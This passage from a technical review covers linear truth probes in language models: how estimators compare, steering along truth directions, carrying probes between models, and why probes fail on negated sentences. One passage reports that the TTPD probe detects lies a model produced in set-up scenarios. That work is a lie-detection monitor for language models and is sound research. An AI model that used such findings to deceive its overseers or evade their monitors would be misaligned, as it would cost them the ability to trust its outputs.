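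In the 7B model, the difference of means did worse than the other two. That model's activations for number statements cluster by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appears. The difference of means does not correct for this variation, which may explain its lower accuracy.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), a post by the user mishajw on the forum LessWrong, made a larger comparison, with about 1,500 probes trained on Llama-2-13B-chat across eight algorithms, 18 datasets and ten layers. It scored each probe by "recovered accuracy", the probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. Average scores again varied little between algorithms, though those that used labels did somewhat better. The best probe, a difference of means fitted at layer 21 to a topic-classification dataset, had an average recovered accuracy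 of 92.8%.

The exception was the covariance-adjusted direction, which did better than the difference of means on the dataset it was computed from but clearly worse than every other algorithm on new datasets. A commenter who had worked on Marks and Tegmark's paper reported the same pattern. Each probe had only 400 training questions, far fewer than the model's 5,120 dimensions, so the covariance was poorly estimated even for the training distribution, and new datasets have different covariances.

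Recovered accuracy can make weak probes look good. On a two-choice dataset where the best probe reaches only 62.5%, random guessing recovers 80% of that accuracy. The scoring also compared answers to the same question or, where answers weren't grouped by question, picked the best threshold, so a probe's result didn't fall when all its scores on a new dataset shifted by the same amount.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose logistic regression instead. They compared it with the difference of means and the covariance-adjusted direction on Llama-3.3-70B, using claims about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Logistic regression with a very weak penalty, using activations averaged over all the tokens of a claim, had the highest average AUROC on kinds of claim that the probe had not been trained on.

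They gave logistic regression an advantage by using it to pick the five best layers before comparing the three estimators at those layers. The comparison would have left out any layer that suited the difference of means but not logistic regression. Their result is a reasonable basis for choosing a probe, but it doesn't establish which estimator transfers best.

### Templated statements and TruthfulQA

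The difference of means classifies well in Marks and Tegmark's experiments but poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many built around common misconceptions, with true and false answers. The two kinds of data differ mainly in how many other properties vary along with truth.

For the difference of means, the separation $d'$ between the classes reduces to

$$d' = \frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert}{\sigma}$$

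where $\sigma$ is the within-class standard deviation along $\Delta\mu$. If the means are 2 units apart and $\sigma$ is 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the AUROC for Gaussian classes is 0.998, which leaves a better estimator almost nothing to gain. If $\sigma$ is 2, $d'$ is 1 and the AUROC is 0.76. A covariance adjustment can then help a great deal, provided that the noise along $\Delta\mu$ also appears in other directions, from which the probe can subtract it.

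Templated statements resemble the first case. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to vary little in anything but truth, and true and false statements separate visibly along the top two principal components. The answers in TruthfulQA differ in subject, length and phrasing, which adds to $\sigma$. The claims Ying and colleagues use are also varied. True and false ones mix along the directions of highest variance, and truth shows up in lower-variance directions, which a covariance adjustment favours.

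Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much the difference of means misses. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of factual and hallucinated responses, including TruthfulQA. The results below are averages over the nine model-dataset combinations.

| Classifier | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression after removing $\Delta\mu$ from the activations | 0.499 |
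| Penalised logistic regression after full whitening | 0.790 |
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Covariance-adjusted direction with a regularised covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |

Belrose and colleagues' theorem on erasure predicts the result in the first row however many directions carried information before erasure, so the result does not show that truth lies along a single direction. It shows only that the estimated $\Delta\mu$ was accurate enough for the theorem to apply to held-out examples.

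The other rows are evidence that the mean shift is not enough for classification. On TruthfulQA alone, the difference of means scored 0.815 to 0.824, depending on the model, while penalised logistic regression scored 0.937 to 0.943. Lee and colleagues call the mean shift necessary but insufficient. They recommend penalised logistic regression, a simple probe that matched or outperformed twelve more elaborate designs.

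Regularisation accounts for much of the spread in the table. Whitening fully adjusts for the estimated covariance, including its noise, and the resulting probe did worse than the difference of means, which makes no adjustment. Shrinking the estimated covariance towards a simpler one closed about 73% of the gap between the difference of means and the best probe.

Lee and colleagues also standardised every coordinate before fitting. Taking the difference of means in standardised coordinates is equivalent to dividing each coordinate of $\Delta\mu$ by its variance, so their version already includes a crude covariance adjustment. Without standardisation, the difference of means can do much worse. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on TruthfulQA with Gemma-3-12B, it had an AUROC of 0.596, compared with 0.968 for the best direction in their family. For Gaussian classes, these values correspond to a $d'$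 of about 0.3 and 2.6.

$\Delta\mu$ may still be a good direction for steering when $\sigma$ is large, because adding it to the activations of false statements moves their mean onto the mean of the true statements, however widely the individual statements are spread.

### Pushing the model's verdict

In their work on inference-time intervention, Kenneth Li and colleagues were among the first to compare steering with a trained probe to steering with the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker cite that work as early evidence that the difference of means can steer better than a probe. Marks and Tegmark then ran a harder test, in which they took a direction from one dataset and used it to try to change the model's verdicts on statements from another.

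The prompt contained two translation statements with their verdicts and a third without one. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the middle group of activations when the third statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true. They measured the model's verdict by $PD$, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. The normalised indirect effect for false statements is

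$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_{\text{shifted}} - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

where $PD^-$ is the average for false statements and $PD^+$ the average for true ones, both without intervention. The effect for true statements has the same form with the signs exchanged. In both cases, 0 means no effect and 1 a complete change of verdict.

| Training set | Estimator | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
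|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cities` | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| `cities` and `neg_cities` | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| `larger_than` | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
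| `larger_than` and `smaller_than` | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| `likely` | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means had a far larger effect than logistic regression on every training set, even though the probes trained on true and false statements classified the translations about equally well. In the 70B model, the gap mostly disappears, and logistic regression has the larger effect in three cells. Most of the 70B effects on true statements are close to 1, so that column is of little use for ranking the estimators.

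Better classification didn't bring a larger effect within a single estimator either. Probes fitted to both number sets classified translations more accurately than probes fitted to `larger_than` alone. But for the difference of means in the 13B model, adding the second set cut the effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

The `likely` rows are even harder to explain. Those directions separate probable from improbable text, and they classify truth worse than chance on some datasets. Yet the difference-of-means direction from `likely` shifted the 13B model's verdicts on false translations almost as strongly as the one from `cities`. Marks and Tegmark leave the question open, but suggest that the test statements may be responsible, because the truth of a translation statement has a correlation of 0.95 with its log probability in the 70B model.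 Pushing the model towards "probable" could therefore have much the same effect as pushing it towards "true".

### Longer and shorter pushes

The table compares pushes of different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction with length 1 and $\theta$ is the vector they add, the rule requires $\hat w \cdot \theta = \hat w \cdot \Delta\mu$. Since $\theta$ points along $\hat w$, it follows that

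$$\theta = (\hat w \cdot \Delta\mu)\,\hat w, \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert = \lVert\Delta\mu\rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the probe direction and $\Delta\mu$. The push is the projection of $\Delta\mu$ onto the probe direction, so it gets shorter as the two directions diverge. Only part of this shorter push points along $\Delta\mu$, and that part has length $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert\cos^2\varphi$. With a cosine of 0.5, the push is half as long as $\Delta\mu$ and moves the activation only a quarter as far along it.

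Suppose the model's verdict responds only to movement along $\Delta\mu$, and in proportion to it. In the 13B results, the effects of the logistic direction trained on `cities` are 17% and 21% of those of the difference of means. A cosine of about 0.41 to 0.46 with $\Delta\mu$ would be enough to produce those figures. At equal length, the same direction would have 41% to 46% of the effect, so differences in the length of the push could account for a good part of the reported gap.

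If the model distinguished true statements from false ones exactly as the probe does, a push of the length this rule sets would be enough to flip the verdict. A weak effect is therefore evidence that the model distinguishes them differently, but not evidence about how well the two directions steer at equal strength. For `likely`, the rule sets the push to the full gap between probable and improbable text, which may differ in size from the gap between true and false statements.

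The logistic and difference-of-means directions are sometimes close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.94 between them for honesty in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, where the honest and dishonest classes overlapped more. Under Marks and Tegmark's rule, these cosines would reduce the movement along $\Delta\mu$ by 12% and 36%. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be the better choice when the classes overlap, because it optimises the boundary between them. That is a good reason to use it for classification, but the direction that classifies best isn't necessarily the best one for steering.

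### The same side effect for every direction

A push that changes the model's answers also disturbs everything else the model does, so Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026) instead compared directions at equal levels of disturbance. They measured disturbance as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each model, they set a small fixed divergence and recorded each direction's steering effect at the strength that produced it.

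They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little under halfway through the model. The directions were $\Delta\mu$ and 13 members of the family $w(\lambda)$, with $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$. For truthfulness, they estimated the directions from the answers to 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other 409. The steering effect is the change in the margin, which is the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer.

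They ran the same tests for sentiment in restaurant and other business reviews. Across both concepts and all three models, classification was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering was strongest much closer to the difference of means, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The truthfulness results were:

| Model | Best AUROC | Effect of $\Delta\mu$ on the margin, in nats | Effect at $\lambda = \tau$, relative to $\Delta\mu$ | Strongest steering |
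|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.21 | near $316\tau$ |
| Qwen | 0.961 | 0.60 | 0.25 | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ |
| Gemma | 0.968 | 0.56 | 0.64 | near $32\tau$ |

A margin change of 0.60 nats multiplies the likelihood of the true answer, relative to its closest false alternative, by about 1.8. The direction that classified truthfulness best steered the model only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means when both had side effects of the same size. In Gemma, the difference of means barely classified truthfulness, yet it moved the margin almost as much as in Qwen.

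No direction in the family steered truthfulness clearly better than $\Delta\mu$. The largest improvement was 9.6%, in Qwen. For sentiment, the best classifier steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. The size of the conflict between classification and steering therefore depends on the concept.

A simple calculation predicts most of the pattern. If the output responds only to movement along $\Delta\mu$, a direction's effect relative to that of $\Delta\mu$ is its cosine with $\Delta\mu$ multiplied by how many times larger a push the budget allows along it. The directions at the classifier end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with $\Delta\mu$, and the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as large along them. The prediction reproduced the shape of the truthfulness curves, with correlations of 0.98 in Llama, 1.00 in Qwen and 0.91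 in Gemma.

The individual values match less closely. At $\lambda = \tau$ the calculation predicts a relative effect of 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Gemma, but the measured values were 0.21 and 0.64. In Gemma, $\Delta\mu$ contains a large component that neither classifies nor steers, which lowers the cosine between $\Delta\mu$ and every other direction and makes the predictions too low.

This calculation also shows how much the scaling rule matters. A direction at a cosine of 0.3 would produce 9% of the movement along $\Delta\mu$ under Marks and Tegmark's rule, but 42% under a fixed budget that allows a push 1.4 times as hard. Sadeghi and Becker's results support Marks and Tegmark's conclusion that the difference of means is usually the stronger intervention, but suggest that part of the margin in the original table came from unequal pushes. The two studies used different models and classifiers,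 so comparing them doesn't show how large that part was.

### How well the result holds up

Sadeghi and Becker varied the budget, the texts, the layer and the method of pushing. With budgets from a quarter to four times the original, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 13% to 27% as much effect on truthfulness as $\Delta\mu$ in Llama and Qwen, and 61% to 72% as much in Gemma.

The choice of texts had a larger effect. In the main experiment, the steering prompt included an instruction to answer literally and cautiously, which the texts used to estimate the directions lacked. When Sadeghi and Becker removed the instruction, the relative effect at $\lambda = \tau$ stayed low in Llama (0.29) and Qwen (0.19) but rose to 1.30 in Gemma, mostly because the effect of $\Delta\mu$ itself fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. The $\lambda$ that steered Gemma most strongly was still larger than the one that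 classified best, but the rule that $\Delta\mu$ steers better than a good classifier no longer held.

Across ten depths in each model, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means ($\Delta\mu$) than the direction that classified best in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where $\Delta\mu$ did not steer the model in the intended direction.

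The same sweep shows that information about truth can be readable at a layer where adding the direction has almost no effect. In Llama, the best classifier's AUROC was 0.946 at layer 10 and still 0.937 at layer 28. Between those layers, the effect of adding $\Delta\mu$ on the truthfulness margin dropped from 0.455 nats to 0.011, even though the budget at layer 28 was larger than at the layer used in the main experiment. By layer 28, the model may already have passed the information to later tokens or determined its answer.

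As another check, Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it. The best steering direction was again closer to the difference of means ($\Delta\mu$) than the best classifier was, in all four cases where rotation could use up the budget. But for truthfulness, an intermediate direction steered 73% better than $\Delta\mu$ in Llama and 40% better in Qwen. Part of that advantage is an artefact, because the method rotated activations more strongly on the test questions than on the neutral text used to set the budget, and this gap was larger for intermediate directions than for $\Delta\mu$. The evidence that the best classifier and the best steering direction differ is therefore much stronger than the evidence that $\Delta\mu$ is the best choice for steering.

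All the truthfulness results come from TruthfulQA, with separate questions for estimating the directions and testing them. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test whether the directions transfer to other truthfulness datasets. The LessWrong comparison suggests that a strong covariance adjustment could lose much of its advantage on those datasets.

### Changed verdicts and changed answers

Steering along a random direction can also change a model's output, so a steering result needs a comparison with directions unrelated to the concept. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested difference-of-means steering in general, not for truth specifically, against three kinds of control direction: ones matched for length, ones extracted from the same examples with shuffled labels, and ones matched for KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The real directions produced an average gain of 0.124 on held-out items, while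 all three controls stayed near zero. Such controls show that the learned direction matters, but, as the paper notes, they don't show that it is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

A specific effect can still be an answer bias. Marks and Tegmark added their direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones. A direction that simply made the word "TRUE" more likely, whatever the statement, would score well on both tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that had to give a truth value of 1 or 0. Pushing along the direction made a truthful answer more likely when the value was 1 and less likely when it was 0, and pushing the opposite way did the reverse. The paper concludes that this pattern could come from either a truth feature that the model uses or some other source of bias between the two answers.

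Sadeghi and Becker's margin is less open to this objection because it compares whole answers to a question rather than the words "TRUE" and "FALSE". A push along the direction could still favour a style that true answers in TruthfulQA share. The margin can also grow without changing the model's answer, since the false answer may remain the most likely.

They did examine generated answers in a separate experiment on 4,000 factual questions, with a direction for "unknown" instead of truth. This direction ran from questions the model answered correctly in at least one of six attempts to questions it never answered correctly. Steering along the difference-of-means estimate of this direction made the model say "I don't know" more often on errors where its answers had varied between attempts. The increase was 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, but only 2 to 5 points on errors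 that the model repeated consistently. A random direction with the same side effect increased "I don't know" answers on the varied errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, respectively.

Steering rarely produced a correct answer. When a model's main answer was wrong but one of its other attempts had been right, steering corrected 11% of errors in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models. A random direction corrected 6% in Llama, and 6% and 9% in the other two. Steering along the "unknown" classifier's direction raised abstention almost as much as steering along the difference of means in Qwen and Gemma, but clearly less in Llama. The conflict between classifying and steering is therefore weaker for this concept than for truthfulness.

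### Directions carried from one model to another

A direction from one model can't be used directly in another, because their activation spaces have different coordinates and often different sizes. For each pair of models $A$ and $B$, Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map on 12,800 neutral texts, so that $h_B \approx M_{A \to B}\,h_A + b$, and a separate map $M_{B \to A}$ in the other direction.

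A probe and a push need different treatment. If a push moves the activation in model $A$ by $\delta$, the map moves the corresponding activation in $B$ by $M_{A \to B}\,\delta$. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so an activation from $B$ must first go back to $A$:

$$w_A \cdot h_A \approx w_A \cdot (M_{B \to A}\,h_B) + \text{constant} = (M_{B \to A}^\top w_A) \cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

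The probe to use in $B$ is therefore $M_{B \to A}^\top w_A$. Truthfulness probes that Sadeghi and Becker carried into Gemma with this formula retained 88% to 89% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, while those carried with the formula for pushes retained only 10%.

Truthfulness probes carried from one model to another with the correct formulas retained 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC across the six ordered pairs of models. The carried difference of means retained 44% to 69% of its steering effect. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an AUROC near 1 changes little even when the separation between the classes shrinks a lot. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation by $d'$ instead, the probes retained less, but still a larger share than the difference of means in all six pairs.

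Errors in the maps may account for some of the lost steering effect. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on held-out neutral text, but only 13% to 26% on the truthfulness texts. Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance for deciding when two models share a way of reading truthfulness but not a way of changing it. Only the transfer from Llama to Gemma met them, and the other five truthfulness pairs were inconclusive.

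## Why do directions learned from affirmative sentences fail on negated ones?

Probes trained only on affirmative sentences often do worse than chance on sentences containing "not", so they must have learned something that reverses when "not" is inserted. Researchers have tried to identify it in several papers since 2023.

### The first tests on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's small non-linear network for LLaMA 30B and trained it at three late layers of the model's 60. They negated statements about science and about companies to make two new test sets, so "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the statements in each set were true.

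They first trained on affirmative statements about other topics, then added the affirmative statements about the test topic and negated statements about the other of the two topics. The table gives the accuracies.

| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, affirmative | Affirmative, other topics | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Science, negated | Affirmative, other topics | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
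| Science, negated | All affirmative, plus negated companies | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Companies, affirmative | Affirmative, other topics | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Companies, negated | Affirmative, other topics | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Companies, negated | All affirmative, plus negated science | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

With affirmative training data, five of the six accuracies on negated statements were below 50%. The extra training data raised all six above chance, but none above 63%, even though the probes had now been trained on the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that coincides with truth in the original datasets but not elsewhere.

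They also trained CCS on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest score CCS can get. The probes had learned to detect the negation, giving affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.99 at layer 56 and 0.97 at layer 60, and negated sentences 0.01 and 0.04.

Normalisation in CCS is supposed to prevent this, because it forces a linear probe to give both groups the same average score before the logistic function. But the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, so they could still tell the groups apart by how their activations were distributed around the average. Levinstein and Herrmann describe similar outcomes with other set-ups, so the hidden layer may not be the whole explanation. However, linear CCS did much better when Marks and Tegmark trained it on city statements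 and their negations in a later model.

### A feature that reverses

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the feature whose correlation with truth reverses under negation is the association between city and country, which they call "close association". This association accompanies truth in "The city of Beijing is in China" and falsehood in "The city of Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on the affirmative sentences in `cities` therefore can't distinguish association from truth.

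At least one measurable property of the text does reverse in this way. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the model assigns to it is 0.85 in `cities` and −0.63 in `neg_cities`. For the Spanish translations, the correlation is 0.95 without negation and −0.89 with it. Given the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country. Probability isn't the same as association, but the two probably go together in sentences like these.

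If a model represents both truth and association, the geometry depends on which of them varies more in the activations. Marks and Tegmark saw three arrangements when they plotted pairs of datasets along their top two principal components:

- **Opposed.** Both datasets separate along the same line, but with the true and false ends swapped. This is what a dominant association feature would produce.
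- **Orthogonal.** Each dataset separates along its own line, at about a right angle to the other. Both features are prominent.
- **Aligned.** Both datasets separate along the same line with the same end true, because truth dominates.

In LLaMA-2-13B, `larger_than` and `smaller_than` were opposed, while in the 70B model they were aligned. The same change appeared across the layers of the 13B model, where `cities` and `neg_cities` were opposed in early layers, roughly orthogonal at layer 12 and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark interpret this as the model first computing something like association, then a more abstract feature that tracks truth in both datasets. They judged these relationships by eye from two-dimensional plots of one model family, though later measurements agree with their judgements.

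### Training on opposites

A small example shows how the reversal arises and how opposite statements remove it. Let the first coordinate of an activation represent truth and the second represent association. Suppose the mean for true statements minus the mean for false statements is (2, 3) for affirmative sentences and (2, −3) for negated ones. Each set is centred on its own mean, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction.

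The difference of means from the affirmative sentences is (2, 3). Its separation on the two sets is

$$d'_{\text{aff}} = \frac{2\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 3}{\sqrt{13}} = 3.61 \qquad d'_{\text{neg}} = \frac{2\cdot 2 - 3\cdot 3}{\sqrt{13}} = -1.39$$

The AUROC is 0.995 on affirmative sentences and 0.16 on negated ones. Collecting more affirmative sentences would not help, because the direction is already the best one for them. Changing the estimator would not help either. When the noise is equal in every direction, the covariance-adjusted direction is also (2, 3), and so is the direction that logistic regression finds with unlimited data.

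If half the training sentences are negated, the second coordinate cancels and the difference of means becomes (2, 0). This direction has an AUROC of 0.92 on both the affirmative set and the negated set. The affirmative score falls from 0.995 because association helps classify affirmative sentences, but a direction that has to work for both polarities can't use it.

A few negated sentences are not enough. If a share $s$ of the training sentences is negated, the difference of means is $(2,\ 3(1-2s))$.

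| Share of negated sentences | Difference of means | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (2, 3) | 0.995 | 0.16 |
| 10% | (2, 2.4) | 0.994 | 0.23 |
| 25% | (2, 1.5) | 0.992 | 0.44 |
| 50% | (2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The ordering of negated sentences stays reversed until they make up more than 28% of the training data. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second test on science, the training data contained 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so about 3% were negated. Their probe was a non-linear network, which can adapt to a small group of examples better than a difference of means can. Its accuracy rose only a little, and the imbalance may be one reason.

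Marks and Tegmark used affirmative and negated statements in equal numbers. Adding `neg_cities` to `cities` improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly through better results on negated translations. The probe may only have learned to handle the word "not", but adding `smaller_than` to `larger_than` also improved average accuracy on the other datasets. Neither of these number datasets contains "not", and both have a very different structure from most of the test sets. Training on opposite statements therefore seems to cancel features besides the ones that negation reverses.

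### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave this picture an explicit mathematical form. Let $\tau_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $j$ in dataset $i$ is true and −1 if it is false, and let $p_i$ be 1 if the dataset is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Their model approximates each activation as

$$\hat h_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

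where $\mu_i$ is the mean activation of the dataset. The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false statements in the same way for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ separates them one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones.

Least-squares regression estimates both directions together, by minimising the total squared distance between the actual activations and the approximation. With equal numbers of true and false statements and of affirmative and negated ones, the solution is simple. Let $t_A$ be half the difference of means for affirmative statements and $t_N$ half the difference for negated ones. Then

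$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A + t_N) \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A - t_N)$$

In the example above, $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 1.5).

The coefficient of $t_P$, $\tau p$, is 1 for both true affirmative sentences and false negated ones. In both cases, the affirmative version of the sentence is true. An activation's position along $t_P$ therefore depends on whether the city is in the country, regardless of what the sentence asserts. This is very close to Marks and Tegmark's "association". The direction doesn't indicate whether a sentence is negated, although some papers call it the polarity direction.

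The model also gives an exact condition for the reversal. The dot product of the two differences is

$$t_A \cdot t_N = (t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

The relative lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ determine whether a difference-of-means direction learned from affirmative sentences works on negated ones. When $t_P$ is longer, the affirmative and negated truth directions are opposed, so the learned direction swaps true and false on negated sentences. When the lengths are equal, the two directions are orthogonal and it scores at chance. When $t_G$ is longer, they are aligned and it transfers.

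In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured these quantities in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using true and false versions of each fact in both affirmative and negated form. At layer 14, the cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415, close to the −0.38 of the worked example. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ are about equally long, this cosine makes $t_P$ roughly one and a half times as long as $t_G$. On held-out affirmative facts, $t_A$ had an AUROC of 0.981, but on negated ones it had only 0.079, while $t_G$ had 0.954.

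### Different estimators, different halves of the plane

Vicidomini also ran a singular value decomposition, closely related to PCA, on differences between paired true and false sentences. The data included both affirmative and negated pairs, and the two sentences in each pair had the same polarity. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$.

Bürger and colleagues' model predicts such a result. The difference within a pair is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative sentences and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. When the products of these differences with themselves are added up, the cross terms cancel:

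$$(t_G + t_P)(t_G + t_P)^\top + (t_G - t_P)(t_G - t_P)^\top = 2\,\big(t_G t_G^\top + t_P t_P^\top\big)$$

If the two directions are orthogonal, the leading component is the longer one, which was $t_P$ in this model. The difference of means on the same sentences would give $t_G$, because $t_P$ cancels in the average.

Pairing each statement with its own negation, as in the CCS experiments, removes $t_P$ from the difference between their activations, because truth and polarity both flip and $\tau p$ stays the same. Once each polarity has been centred, only $2\tau t_G$ remains. The same sentences can therefore yield two nearly perpendicular "truth directions", depending on how a researcher pairs them and which estimator they use.

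### The classifier

Centring each polarity separately requires knowing which sentences are negated, and a classifier for new text doesn't have that information. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), estimates it from the activation:

1. Estimate $t_G$ from centred activations of true and false statements of both polarities.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Its weight vector $v$ is a polarity direction in the literal sense.
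3. Project each activation onto $t_G$ and $v$, and fit a second logistic regression that predicts truth from those two numbers.

The final score is

$$a\,(t_G \cdot h) + b\,(v \cdot h) + c = (a\,t_G + b\,v)\cdot h + c$$

so TTPD is still a linear probe with one direction. The term in $v$ shifts the threshold for negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ helps to explain why earlier probes failed, but the classifier makes no use of it.

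Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, describe the first step differently. In their version, least squares predicts the truth labels from the activations:

$$\theta_t = (\bar X^\top \bar X)^{-1}\bar X^\top y$$

where $\bar X$ holds the centred activations and $y$ the labels. Bürger and colleagues' equation predicts activations from labels. The order matters, because predicting activations from labels gives a difference of means, whereas predicting labels from activations gives the covariance-adjusted direction, up to its length. Two implementations of TTPD could therefore start from quite different truth directions.

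Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional structure in models from several families, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. TTPD classified simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. They report 93.8% (±1.5 points) on 52 more realistic scenarios, in which the model itself produced lies after some preliminary context. On the same scenarios, logistic regression reached 79% (±8) and CCS 73% (±12). With a suitable estimator, training on short factual sentences, both affirmative and negated, was therefore enough for good results on quite different text.

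### How the two directions change with depth

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues estimated $t_G$ and $t_P$ at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the truth-related variance each explained. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling.

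A logistic probe trained on affirmative city statements separated held-out affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data worked well on both. These transfer results are roughly what the condition on the lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ predicts, since the reversed ranking ends at about the depth where the two directions are equally long.

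Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues may have studied that stage because they picked the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are orthogonal, both add to the gap between true and false statements within a single-polarity dataset, so the ratio tends to be higher in layers where both are strong.

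The equation still holds in later layers, where $t_P$ is small and it reduces to a single direction. But the results count against the stronger claim that a model's representation of truth always has two dimensions. Even at layer 12, the two directions' shares of the truth-related variance add up to about two thirds. If the directions are close to orthogonal, about a third of that variance lies outside the plane they span.

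The change with depth also supports choosing $t_G$ and $t_P$ as the axes of the plane. At a single layer, $t_A$ and $t_N$ span the same plane and fit the data equally well, so the fit does not show that the model represents "true" and "true without the *not*" as separate quantities. Across layers, one of $t_G$ and $t_P$ fades while the other grows, as expected if the model follows Marks and Tegmark's sequence of looking up the fact and then applying the negation. However, the layer-by-layer figures for the two directions come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the transfer result comes from a single pair of templates about cities.

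### Depth or capability

Another explanation, from *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, is that the failure depends on how capable the model is. Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negations. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
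| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the models, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed it to the probes. The worked example supports Bao and colleagues on this point, since no estimator using only affirmative sentences could have avoided the reversal.

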